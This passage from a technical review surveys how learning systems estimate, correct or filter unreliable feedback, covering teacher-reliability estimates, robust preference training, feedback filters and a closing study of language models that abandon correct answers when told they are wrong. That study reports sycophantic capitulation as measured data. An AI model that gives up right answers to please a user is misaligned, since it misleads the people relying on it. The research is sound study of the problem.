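Cederborg and colleagues used one reliability estimate, 0.7, for all 26 volunteers. The learner still benefited from their comments, so Advise can work with a rough estimate, at least in a small game with a task reward.

### Estimating reliability during learning

A learner cannot tell how reliable a single teacher is from the labels alone. If a teacher calls an action "right" eight times and "wrong" twice, the action may be good and the teacher correct 80 percent of the time, or the action may be bad and the teacher wrong 80 percent of the time. Both explanations fit the labels equally well, so the learner needs other evidence.

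Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, take that evidence from the task reward. If P is the current probability that an action is the best one, their estimate of the teacher's consistency for that action is:

C = (P × number of "rights" + (1 − P) × number of "wrongs") / total number of labels

With eight "rights" and two "wrongs", C is 0.74 if P is 0.9, but 0.26 if P is 0.1. The method starts with C at 0.5, where the labels have no effect on P, so the first value of P depends only on the rewards the learner has experienced. It then recalculates P and C in turn, and averages C over the situations the learner encounters to get one consistency for each teacher.

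In a simulated Pac-Man game with eight teachers, who were right between 20 and 90 percent of the time, the learner's estimate of each teacher's reliability converged on the correct value. The learner did better with these estimates than it did alone or when it assumed that every teacher was 80 percent reliable. A teacher who was right 20 percent of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80 percent of the time, because the learner's estimate led it to reverse the first teacher's labels. When the learner instead assumed that the first teacher was 80 percent reliable, that teacher severely harmed learning.

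A learner can also choose when to ask for feedback. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) had the learner review its recent actions and ask about the ones whose quality it was least sure of. It also kept a range of plausible values for each teacher's reliability, which prevented it from drawing firm conclusions from a few labels. The four simulated teachers were right 90, 80, 60 and 30 percent of the time.

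One task was to control the blood glucose of three simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The table shows the percentage of time that glucose stayed in the healthy range during training.

| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

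Most of the gain came from having feedback at all, and choosing the questions added another 5 to 8 points. The choice of questions mattered more on maps where the learner had to pass through particular gates than in games with many routes to success, where it made little difference. Erskine and colleagues also found that when they knew a teacher's true consistency, using it directly worked better than estimating it.

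The questions that help a learner most with its task may be poor tests of the teacher's reliability. In Yamagata and colleagues' formula, if P is 0.5, the estimate of C is also 0.5 whatever the teacher said. To find out whether a teacher is reliable, a learner has to ask about actions whose quality it already knows, and it learns little else from the answers.

Some learners have no task reward to check their teachers' feedback against. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) therefore estimates each teacher's reliability from its agreement with the others. It combines the teachers' verdicts, then raises its estimate for those who agreed with the result and lowers it for those who did not. The change is larger when the combined verdict is more certain. In a simulation with 50 teachers and 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the method was more accurate than a simple majority vote in almost all conditions.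 The exception was when all the teachers were equally reliable, which left no differences to discover, and were right less than 75 percent of the time. The method assumes that more than half of the teachers are better than chance.

### Judging feedback by its effect

A learner can also test a piece of advice by trying it and checking whether performance improves. In *M³HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three simulated cooks to prepare salads together in a version of the video game Overcooked. Up to five times during training, a person watched recordings and wrote comments, for example that the red chef should fetch the onion. A language model turned each comment into an additional reward, in this case for moving closer to the onion. After more training, the system increased the new reward's weight if the cooks' score on the original task had risen since the comment, and reduced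 it otherwise.

On one of the harder tasks, the cooks earned an average of 102.7 points with these adjustments and 68.7 without them. The researchers also tested false praise, telling the cooks that they had made two salads and had nothing to improve when they had coordinated badly. Their performance stayed slightly below that of cooks trained without feedback. This is a milder test than an instruction to do the wrong thing would be, because "nothing to improve" suggests no change in behaviour.

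The rule also can't easily separate the effect of a comment from the effect of more practice. A cook who is still improving may score higher after a useless comment, and the rule then gives that comment more weight. And because the rule measures success by the original reward, it will penalise good advice about anything that reward leaves out. If a person tells the coffee robot to move more slowly around children and it delivers fewer cups as a result, the rule gives that advice less weight.

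Wang and colleagues prove that bad advice can cause only one limited loss of performance, no matter how many times people give it. The proof assumes, among other things, that the system can measure performance accurately. The cooks played thousands of games between comments, which a physical robot could not easily do.

### Correcting a judge with known error rates

If the learner knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the judge's verdicts on average without knowing which ones are wrong. Suppose a judge gives a reading of 1 for "yes, the task succeeded" and 0 for "no". Let e0 be the false-yes rate, the share of failures that the judge calls successes, and e1 the false-no rate, the share of successes that it calls failures. The corrected reward is:

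(reading − e0) / (1 − e0 − e1)

The average reading is e0 after a failure and 1 − e1 after a success. Subtracting e0 moves the average for failures to 0, and dividing by the difference between the two averages moves the average for successes to 1. That difference equals J, the measure of useful information in Rad and colleagues' theory.

If a teacher says "yes" to 10 percent of failures (e0 = 0.1) and "no" to 30 percent of successes (e1 = 0.3), a "yes" becomes a reward of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and a "no" becomes −0.1/0.6, or about −0.17. The average reward is then 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 for a success and 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0 for a failure.

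The correction removes the bias but makes individual rewards vary more. If both error rates are 0.45, a "yes" becomes 5.5 and a "no" becomes −4.5, so the learner needs many more rewards before their average is reliable.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) applied this to AI agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A second AI model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers estimated this judge's error rates separately for each operating system, using tasks with known outcomes, and trained the agents on other tasks. The table shows success rates on three benchmarks when each operating system had its own agent.

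| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge's raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdicts | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Corrected verdicts were 5.1 points better than raw ones on average, but the reason is unclear. Within one operating system, the correction shifts and rescales every reward in the same way. Discounting aside, this does not change which behaviour earns the most on average, and Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such changes should not, in theory, affect training methods of this kind. The gain may therefore come from the size of the training updates, or partly from chance, as the success rates have no error bars. The correction should matter more when one agent learns from verdicts with different error rates, since it puts them on the same scale. But for a single agent trained on all three operating systems,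 the gain was only 1.4 to 2 points.

### Wrong labels in preference training

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the model more likely to give the chosen answer and less likely to give the rejected one. If people choose the wrong answer at random with a known error rate e, a similar correction applies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for this method, called robust DPO:

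corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss with the label as given − e × loss with the label reversed) / (1 − 2e)

The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. At an error rate of 10 percent, the formula multiplies the loss for the original label by 1.125 and subtracts 0.125 times the loss for the reversed label. The guide suggests that most real error rates are between 5 and 20 percent.

This treats every label as equally doubtful. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead assume that most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong. Their method, R3M, can be used with DPO or with a separate *reward model*, which learns to predict people's choices by giving each answer a score r. The standard formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is a function that turns any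 number into a probability between 0 and 1. R3M adds an allowance δ for each label:

probability of the label = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + δ)

A large δ explains a strange choice as a mistake by the person, so the scores don't have to change much to fit it. To prevent the model from explaining away every label, training charges a penalty of λ for each unit of δ. The best value of δ for a label is:

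δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − (r_chosen − r_rejected), 0)

If λ is 0.5, the logarithm is zero and δ is positive only when the reward model prefers the rejected answer. If the model scores the rejected answer 3 points higher, δ is 3. The label still influences training, but no more than a label on two answers with equal scores. Without δ, its influence would be almost twice as large. R3M limits the effect of a suspicious label, whereas filters such as RIME discard it.

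Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned scores can become as accurate as they would be with clean data, provided that the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the total, for example from 100 in 10,000 labels to 1,000 in a million. A teacher who makes mistakes at a constant rate of 10 percent does not meet this condition, and the guaranteed limit on the scores' error then stops shrinking as data accumulate.

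R3M did better in experiments than its assumptions guarantee. The researchers trained simulated robots on preferences with three kinds of mistake: choosing wrongly between similar clips, judging mainly by the end of a clip, and choosing wrongly when the difference was clearest. R3M had higher average returns than standard training in every condition except one, in which only 6.25 percent of the labels were wrong. The ranges of results for the two methods sometimes overlapped.

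They also trained the language model Llama 2 on existing collections of human preferences and used another AI model to compare its answers with those of the original model. In dialogue, the trained model won 63.5 percent of comparisons with R3M and 57.2 percent with ordinary DPO. In summarisation, it won 62.3 percent with R3M and 60.0 percent with DPO. A method that discarded suspicious labels and trained again reached 63.2 percent in summarisation with twice the computation, but only 53.3 percent in dialogue.

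R3M flagged 1.2 percent of the dialogue labels and 10.8 percent of the summarisation labels by giving them a positive δ. Bukharin and colleagues interpret these flags as signs of wrong labels, and the AI judge agreed less often with the flagged labels than with the rest. But the number of flagged labels depends on λ, and a flagged label may reflect an unusual preference rather than a mistake.

More recent methods allow the chance of error to differ between labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains a second model to estimate the probability that each label is reversed, using features such as the lengths of the two answers. The method starts from the language model's judgements early in training, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. *PORT* (2026) covers both labels reversed at random and mistakes between answers that are hard to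 tell apart, and gives different weights to an answer's individual tokens (words or parts of words). The features limit what such methods can detect. A model given only the answers' lengths can learn that people are less reliable when one answer is much longer, but not that they are less reliable about chemistry.

### Reliability that varies and errors that teachers share

The main objection to this approach is that a single reliability figure hides systematic errors. A teacher who comments equally often on the coffee robot's five steps, but is always wrong about the capsule holder, has a C of exactly 0.8. Even when the learner estimates this average correctly, after three comments on the holder Advise assigns a 98 percent probability to the false conclusion that closing it empty is good. After ten, the odds are about a million to one.

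Yamagata and colleagues propose estimating consistency separately for groups of states, and Sumyk and Kosovan suggest separate error rates for different types of task, but both papers leave this to future work. One obstacle is the amount of evidence required. If a teacher makes 1,000 comments spread evenly over 50 situations, each situation gets only 20. Even if the learner knew which of those were correct, an estimated accuracy of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.09. The learner also has to group situations in a way that matches the teacher's mistakes. Grouping situations by the position of the robot's arm would not help with a teacher who misjudges only one brand of capsule.

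A judge's error rates can also change during training. Sumyk and Kosovan point out that an improving agent reaches screens that were rare when they measured the judge's mistakes, and the judge may be better or worse at assessing those. A correction based on the earlier error rates may therefore be wrong, even if those rates were accurate when measured.

Adding teachers helps only if they make different mistakes. Yamagata and colleagues multiply the teachers' probabilities together, which assumes their errors are independent. If three teachers with C = 0.8 approve an action, the combined odds in its favour are 64 to 1. But if none of them can see the capsule holder, their agreement is worth no more than one opinion, so the odds should be at most 4 to 1. Guo and colleagues' method would make the problem worse, because if three out of five teachers share the mistake, they usually win the vote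 and gain trust, while the two who can see the holder lose trust.

An independent check can expose a mistake that the teachers share, but only if it measures what they have got wrong. If the coffee robot runs the machine without a capsule and delivers a cup of hot water, the sensor in the tray still awards points and the teachers say "right". The learner then concludes that the teachers are more reliable than it had thought.

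## The view that doubtful feedback should be filtered out

Advocates of filtering argue that a learner should ignore doubtful feedback entirely, whereas a learner that estimates its teacher's reliability still learns a little from almost every signal. For example, if a robot serving coffee spills a cup and hears a polite "thank you", learning from the remark may do more harm than waiting for a clearer comment. To filter feedback, the robot needs a way to measure its certainty and a rule for how certain it must be before it learns.

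### When a signal is worth using

Suppose that learning from a right signal gains g, learning from a wrong one costs h, and ignoring a signal has no effect. If p is the probability that the signal is right, the average result of using it is:

pg − (1 − p)h

This is positive when p is greater than the confidence threshold, h/(g + h). If a wrong signal does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 0.5, and the learner should use any signal that is more likely to be right than wrong, which matches the averaging view. The threshold rises to 0.8 if the harm is four times the gain, and to 0.9 if it is nine times.

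A learner that receives only "right" or "wrong" can also reverse the signal. If the signal is correct with probability p, the reversed signal is correct with probability 1 − p. When the harm from a wrong signal is four times the gain from a correct one, the learner should follow signals with p above 0.8, reverse those with p below 0.2 and ignore the rest.

The rule comes from the theory of classification with a reject option, in which a machine may decline to answer. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct answers in a system for recognising printed characters, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way to trade errors against rejections. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) expresses Chow's threshold in terms of the penalties w_e for a wrong answer, w_c for a correct one and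 w_r for declining to answer. Answering is worthwhile if the chance of error is at most (w_r − w_c)/(w_e − w_c). With w_r = 0, w_c = −g and w_e = h, this limit equals g/(g + h), so the signal must be right with a probability of at least h/(g + h).

The learner doesn't need to know p exactly. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

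Abstaining is most useful when a learner can't adjust the size of its response. If it can, a signal with a 60 percent chance of being right may justify a small update. Advise treats weak evidence this way. Wei and colleagues told their neural-network version of Advise how often the simulated teacher was right. Compared with having no teacher, a simulated arm collected about 16 percent more reward when every label was right, 4 percent more when 75 percent were right, and about 2 percent less when 60 percent were right, averaged over 100 random settings. The last two differences were not statistically significant, so at 60 percent the learner might have done just as well by ignoring the teacher.

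### Why confidence has to be calibrated

Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the frequency of correct signals. For example, 80 percent of the signals with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Chow's rule can do harm when confidence is not calibrated. Suppose g is 1, h is 4 and a filter assigns a confidence of 0.9 to signals that are right only 70 percent of the time. The learner uses them and loses an average of 0.5 per signal. If the filter instead assigns 0.7 to signals that are right 90 percent of the time, the learner discards them and misses an average gain of 0.5 per signal.

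*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that such probabilities are especially difficult to estimate with deep neural networks. When the estimates are wrong, a single threshold may no longer be best. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, proposed a separate threshold for each class. If people praise too readily, a feedback-augmented learner could require more confidence to accept "right" than to accept "wrong".

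Fumera and colleagues tested their proposal by identifying crops in remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at every rejection rate they examined, up to 20 percent. However, they chose the thresholds using the same images they used to measure accuracy, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust.

Designers of feedback filters have mostly set thresholds by trial and error rather than by estimating g and h. Many filters' confidence scores are also not probabilities, so a score of 0.8 may mean different things in different filters.

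### Comparing feedback with the task reward

The total reward at the end of an attempt can serve as an independent check on the feedback given during it. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, use this check in a filter called REPaIR. After each attempt, REPaIR goes through every combination of state, action and feedback that occurred, and records the highest total reward of any attempt containing that combination. If B is this highest total, and B_min and B_max are the lowest and highest values recorded for any combination, the trust in a "right" is:

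trust = (B − B_min) / (B_max − B_min)

The trust in a "wrong" is 1 minus the trust in a "right". Praise therefore gains trust if the action has been part of a successful attempt, and criticism gains trust if it has not. REPaIR keeps a signal if its trust reaches an upper threshold, reverses it if its trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it otherwise. It then passes the result to an ordinary learning algorithm.

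Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR on a simulated task in which a learner had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. The learner received 100 points for stopping with the right arrangement, lost 10 for stopping with a wrong one, and lost 1 for any other action. The simulated teacher gave correct feedback in some randomly chosen states and wrong feedback in the rest, so its errors were systematic.

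The team added REPaIR to Advise and to two versions of TAMER+RL, an algorithm that learns to predict the teacher's feedback. TAMER-P sometimes follows the predicted feedback instead of the learned policy, while TAMER-W adds it to the estimated value of each action. Each algorithm has a setting for how much to trust the teacher. The team fixed it at 0.8 with REPaIR and compared the results with those of the same algorithm without REPaIR at ten values of the setting. In the table, the first number is the percentage of those ten values that REPaIR significantly beat, and the second is the percentage that significantly beat REPaIR.

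| States with correct feedback | Advise | TAMER-P | TAMER-W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 / 40 | 70 / 20 | 70 / 20 |
| 20% | 60 / 0 | 70 / 20 | 70 / 10 |
| 40% | 100 / 0 | 80 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 60% | 50 / 30 | 0 / 40 | 30 / 40 |
| 80% | 50 / 20 | 0 / 40 | 30 / 30 |
| 100% | 60 / 30 | 30 / 50 | 10 / 60 |

REPaIR helped most when the teacher was wrong in most states. With a teacher who was right in 60 or 80 percent of states, it never significantly beat TAMER-P and did worse than 40 percent of that algorithm's settings. The best results came from matching the trust setting to the teacher's actual quality, so REPaIR is mainly useful when nobody knows that quality in advance.

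The lower and upper thresholds were 0.05 and 0.85 for TAMER-P, 0 and 0.95 for TAMER-W, and 0.05 and 0.35 for Advise. If trust were a calibrated probability, an upper threshold of 0.35 would imply that a wrong signal does only about half as much harm as a right one does good. But the trust score only ranks past rewards, so Chow's rule cannot determine its thresholds.

A physical test gave less clear results. A robot arm had to find and grasp a cup while a camera system judged whether each movement brought the arm closer. The gripper completely blocked the camera's view of the cup in a quarter of the positions. The arm's learning score over 40 attempts averaged 1,788 with REPaIR, 1,680 with Advise at a trust setting of 0.8, and 1,027 with Advise at 0.2. Each setup was run only five times, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

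REPaIR assumes that the task reward is correct. It also needs the reward to vary, and the coffee robot's reward doesn't vary until it delivers its first full cup. Feedback would help most in those early attempts. After that delivery, every action in the successful attempt shares the credit. If the robot took a pointless detour and the person correctly said "wrong", REPaIR may reverse the comment because the attempt ended well. A small penalty for each step reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

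Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2023) later introduced CLEAR in *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback*. CLEAR uses the learning curve, the record of how a learner's reward changes during training, to judge feedback. In a study with people, it raised the share of correct feedback from 57.5 to 65 percent. It also matched or outperformed reinforcement learning without a teacher in every case they tested.

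By the averaging formula, raising the accuracy of feedback from 57.5 to 65 percent doubles its average strength. If the remaining errors are random, a learner then needs only a quarter as many comments. But CLEAR also depends on a correct task reward, and practice can be mistaken for the effect of a comment, as with the simulated cooks.

### Training a classifier to find wrong labels

When there is no task reward, a filter can look for labels that don't fit the pattern of the others. In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) train a classifier to predict whether the teacher will approve of an action in a given state. They first train it on a small set of labels known to be correct, then use it to sort batches of new labels by loss, which is high when a label contradicts the classifier's prediction.

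If the teacher's error rate is 30 percent, CANDERE-COACH keeps the 70 percent of labels with the lowest loss. It reverses some of the labels with the highest loss and discards the rest. The learner and the classifier train on the resulting labels. Like the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, CANDERE-COACH relies on networks learning general patterns before they fit wrong labels.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, finding a key to open a door, and landing a spacecraft. They used a trained program as the teacher and reversed some of its labels at random. With a limited number of labels, the method outperformed ordinary learning from feedback on all three tasks at a 30 percent error rate. At 40 percent, it still had the best average results, but its pole balancing was unstable and its landings scored below the threshold for success.

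The ordinary learner also learned to balance the pole at a 40 percent error rate when feedback was unlimited, though slowly. This agrees with the averaging view. The filter was valuable because it helped the learner learn more from limited feedback.

The small initial set of correct labels mattered. In pole-balancing tests with a 30 percent error rate, a version of the method whose classifier did not keep learning needed 30 correct labels to succeed and 35 to perform well. The full method still worked when 10 or 20 percent of its initial labels were wrong, but it performed worse when 30 percent were wrong.

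The classifier also has to keep training as the learner reaches new situations, because a fixed classifier became less accurate as the learner explored. With continued training, when 30 percent of the labels were wrong, the share of correct labels among those the classifier kept eventually rose to about 95 percent. But training on the labels it had selected could make the classifier worse. In the landing task, a version that discarded suspicious labels without reversing any did worse than learning with no filter, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the effect of wrong labels on the classifier.

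CANDERE-COACH assumes that errors are random and that the designer knows how common they are. If the designer assumes an error rate of 30 percent but the actual rate is 10 percent, the initial selection excludes correct labels that make up at least 20 percent of the total. Systematic errors are consistent with one another, so the classifier can learn them as easily as a correct pattern. Li and colleagues have not yet tested the method on feedback from people or on errors that depend on the situation.

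### Filtering preferences with a reward model

*RIME* filters people's choices between two clips of a robot's behaviour. It uses a reward model to calculate the probability of each choice, and the loss for a label is the negative logarithm of that probability. The filter's threshold comes from a short argument. If the loss on every correct label is at most ρ, the model gives each correct choice a probability of at least e^(−ρ). It therefore gives a wrong choice a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), which means that:

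loss on a wrong label ≥ −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

If ρ is 0.1, the limit is about 2.35, equivalent to a probability of 9.5 percent. RIME keeps labels whose loss is below a threshold based on this limit. The threshold includes some tolerance, mostly early in training, because unfamiliar behaviour can produce a high loss even when the label is correct. RIME reverses a label only if its loss exceeds 6.9, which means the model gave the person's choice a probability of less than one in a thousand. It leaves out labels whose loss falls between the two thresholds.

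The argument is partly circular in practice. RIME can't measure the loss on labels known to be correct, so it estimates ρ from the labels it accepted in the previous update. If some of those labels are wrong, the threshold will be wrong too.

In simulations with error rates from 10 to 30 percent, RIME beat PEBBLE, the unfiltered method on which it is based, on five of six tasks and roughly matched it on the sixth. For example, RIME succeeded at pressing a button 86 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for PEBBLE. RIME still needed more feedback as errors became more common (see table). The walking scores are out of 1,000, and the button scores are percentages.

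| Task | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Four-legged walking | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Pressing a button | 99.9 | 92.2 | 38.8 | 80.0 |

RIME also had higher average scores than PEBBLE on four tasks with a simulated teacher who gave too much weight to the end of each clip, though the results varied widely between runs. This is some evidence that the filter can help with errors other than random reversals.

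Five students with no background in robotics made 100 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40 percent of their choices disagreed with a scoring rule written by experts. RIME learned to perform consecutive backflips and scored much higher than PEBBLE. Some of the disagreements may have been reasonable differences of opinion about what makes a good backflip, so the students' true error rate is uncertain.

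### Giving extra weight to labels that fit

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, used a gentler filter for feedback decoded from brain signals. Their decoder recognised people's reactions with only 55 to 73 percent accuracy in most cases. They trained a network to predict whether an action was good. They then copied a label into a second store, the *purified buffer*, if it matched the network's prediction and the network was confident enough. Training used both stores, so labels that failed the test still had some influence.

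The network produced two numbers for each action, the evidence that it was good (G) and the evidence that it was bad (B). Its confidence was:

(G + B) / (G + B + 2)

Confidence is 0.8 with eight units of evidence for "good" and none for "bad". It is also 0.8 with four units for each, although the network then assigns equal probability to "good" and "bad". The score measures the total amount of evidence, so it can't serve as p in Chow's rule.

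In simulations where 60 percent of the labels were right, about 80 percent of those in the purified buffer were right, and when 70 percent were right, the buffer reached 88 percent. Removing the buffer reduced the performance of the policy learned from feedback by 23 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second. The method also requested feedback only when it had low confidence that an action was good, and removing this restriction reduced performance by 55 percent in the first case and 43 percent in the second. Choosing when to ask therefore mattered more than the filter, especially when the labels were less accurate.

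Wang and colleagues then tested the system with six people who watched a simulated arm reach around an obstacle. Feedback from four of them helped the arm learn, but feedback from the other two did not. The decoder classified those two people's signals with about 51 percent accuracy. Purifying the buffer depends on most labels being right, because otherwise the network has no correct pattern to learn.

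### Rejecting predictions on which networks disagree

A learner that receives only a few hundred comments from a person may train a network to predict what the person would have said in other situations. These predictions may be wrong even when the comments are sound, particularly in situations unlike any the person has judged. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) therefore filters the predictions but not the person's own comments.

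FRESH uses ten small networks that share their early layers but train on different random selections of the feedback. It measures confidence as 1 minus the standard deviation of their predictions. If confidence is high enough, FRESH adds a small reward when the learner takes the action the networks predict to be best or reaches a state they predict to be good. If confidence is too low, it adds no reward.

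In the Atari game Bowling, FRESH scored an average of 187, compared with about 154 for an expert human player and 70.5 for the best comparison algorithm that learned from the game reward alone. In Skiing, it equalled the expert. The best thresholds in Bowling kept about 97 percent of the action predictions and 85 percent of the state predictions. Results were worse when Xiao and colleagues rejected about 15 percent of the action predictions or accepted 97 percent of the state predictions. Using one network instead of ten also lowered the score. These results are some evidence that the filter helped, although most of the predictions were worth using.

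Agreement between the networks is an imperfect measure of confidence. For actions, FRESH calculates the spread of their ID numbers, so a disagreement between actions 1 and 4 counts for more than one between actions 1 and 2, even though the numbering is arbitrary. All ten networks also learn from the same person, so they can agree on that person's systematic errors. FRESH can detect unfamiliar situations, but it relies on the feedback in familiar ones being mostly right.

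### Filters that confirm the learner's mistakes

More generally, filters that compare feedback with the learner's current beliefs are vulnerable to *self-confirmation*, which means discarding a correction because it contradicts the belief it would fix.

Suppose the coffee robot assigns a 95 percent probability to the false conclusion that an action is good, and a teacher with a random error rate of 20 percent says "wrong". The probability that the teacher is right, according to the robot's beliefs, is:

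(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.17

With a threshold of 0.8, the robot ignores the comment. If it also reverses signals below 0.2, it treats the criticism as praise and becomes more certain of its mistake. The calculation is reasonable for a single comment if the robot's 95 percent confidence is calibrated. But if the robot discards each comment and judges the next one from the same starting point, it can reject a hundred corrections.

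A learner that keeps track of the comments can avoid this. Each independent "wrong" multiplies the odds that the action is bad by four, raising the probability from 5 percent to 17, then 46, 77 and 93 percent. The evidence passes the threshold after the fourth comment. The threshold should therefore apply to the combined evidence about an action, since applying it to each comment separately can hide a consistent correction.

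Self-confirmation can also make a filter look better than it is. Suppose a learner is right in 95 percent of situations, its teacher is right 80 percent of the time whether or not the learner is right, and the filter keeps only labels that agree with the learner. The filter keeps 77 percent of the labels, and nearly 99 percent of those are right, but it discards every label that could correct the learner. A high share of correct labels, such as the 95 percent in Li and colleagues' experiment or the 88 percent in the purified buffer, therefore doesn't show whether the filter kept the most useful ones.

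The experiments with RIME show that a filter's performance can depend heavily on the reward model's starting point. To improve that starting point, RIME trains the reward model to give higher rewards to unfamiliar states before it receives any feedback. In the two-legged walking task with a 30 percent error rate, the robot scored 431 with neither this pretraining nor the filter, 457 with the filter alone and 741 with both. In the button-pressing task, however, the filter alone raised the success rate from 22 to 65 percent, so it can help even without the pretraining.

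Filters can reduce self-confirmation by keeping rejected labels and re-evaluating them after the model has changed. Wang and colleagues keep every label in their main store, both for this purpose and for training. But their learner requests feedback only on actions it is uncertain about, so it may never request feedback on an action it is confidently wrong about. An independent check, such as REPaIR's reward, may expose such a mistake.

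### Lowering trust and restoring it

A learner can slow all of its learning while something seems wrong and speed up again later, instead of rejecting individual signals. Zhang, Su and Li (2026) base this approach on *value errors* in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*. These are the differences between the reward a learner predicted and the reward estimated from its latest experience. The method compares the variance of recent errors with a running average. If the variance is below the average, a trust score between 0 and 1 rises by a small amount. Otherwise, the score falls by a larger amount. The trust score determines the learning rate.

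Trusting feedback less while the learner's value errors are unstable could limit the damage from a burst of bad feedback without permanently excluding the teacher. But a valid correction can also make value errors less stable, because it changes what the learner expects. A consistently wrong teacher may cause no instability, so the learner would continue to trust the feedback.

The rule for updating trust could also drive a learner's trust towards zero when its errors are not getting worse. Trust rises on average only if the variance is below its running average in more than d/(u + d) of the updates, which is 80 percent if trust falls four times as fast as it rises. If the learner's errors fluctuate around a constant level, the variance may be below average only about half the time.

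Zhang and colleagues tested the method with artificial errors rather than human feedback. They took 23 saved versions of a learner and randomly reversed the sign of its estimated advantages, so that training sometimes discouraged good actions and encouraged bad ones. After the disturbance, the method had a higher final return than ordinary training in 13 cases and a lower one in 10. It recovered more efficiently in 12 cases and less efficiently in 11. These results are weak evidence of a benefit, since a fair coin would produce at least 13 heads in 23 tosses about a third of the time.

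The controller in these experiments also reduced the learning rate when the learner's total reward fell sharply, whereas the proposed theory relies on the variance of value errors. It did better after moderate disturbances, recovering more efficiently in six of eight cases, but eight cases are too few to establish when the method works. Whether temporary distrust helps a learner with an unreliable human teacher remains untested.

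## The view that a model can be trained to reject bad feedback

A model can learn to judge feedback itself instead of relying on a filter. Most of this work concerns language models, which can read a comment and compare it with the information they have about the question. Some systems instead use a separate judge that reads users' reactions.

### What good rejection looks like

Suppose a model is 90 percent sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and a user who is right 70 percent of the time says "wrong". If the user judges right and wrong answers equally well, the probability that the answer is right becomes:

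(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

The model should keep its answer. If it had been only 60 percent sure, the same comment would have lowered the probability that its answer was right to 39 percent, and the model should switch. On yes-or-no questions, the rule is to keep the answer if the model's confidence is higher than the user's accuracy.

A stubborn model would keep its answer whether the criticism was valid or false, and an obedient one would switch either way. Distinguishing good rejection from stubbornness therefore requires measuring both the share of right answers that a model abandons after false criticism and the share of wrong answers that it corrects after valid criticism. A stubborn model would score perfectly on the first measure but correct none of its wrong answers.

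Suppose a model's accuracy before feedback is a, the user's accuracy is q, and the model abandons a share b of its right answers and repairs a share c of its wrong ones when the user says "wrong". If it keeps its answer whenever the user approves, the feedback changes its accuracy by:

(1 − a)qc − a(1 − q)b

An accurate model has more right answers that feedback could spoil than wrong answers that it could fix. If a is 0.9 and q is 0.7, c has to be almost four times b for the feedback to do no harm.

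Questions with many possible answers are harder. If the model's answer has a 39 percent chance of being right, the remaining 61 percent may be spread over dozens of alternatives. Switching helps only if one of them has a higher chance than the original answer, so it can be sensible to keep an answer that is probably wrong. The model should also treat a comment that gives a reason differently from a bare "wrong". If a user points out that a calculation has lost a minus sign, the model can check that line, and the user's track record hardly matters.

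### How language models respond to "wrong"

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The model first learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, then trained on its own correct answers, and finally trained on pairs of right and wrong answers using DPO. They then showed the model its earlier answers to 5,000 test reactions, each with a message that did not depend on whether the answer was right. The table shows the effects of these messages after the final stage of training, when 41.6 percent of the model's first answers were right.

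| Message | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| "Review your answer" | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| There may be an issue with it | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| It is wrong | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| An evaluator marked it wrong | 30.1% | 5.8% |
| It is correct | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| None (a new attempt without the earlier answer) | 25.1% | 17.4% |

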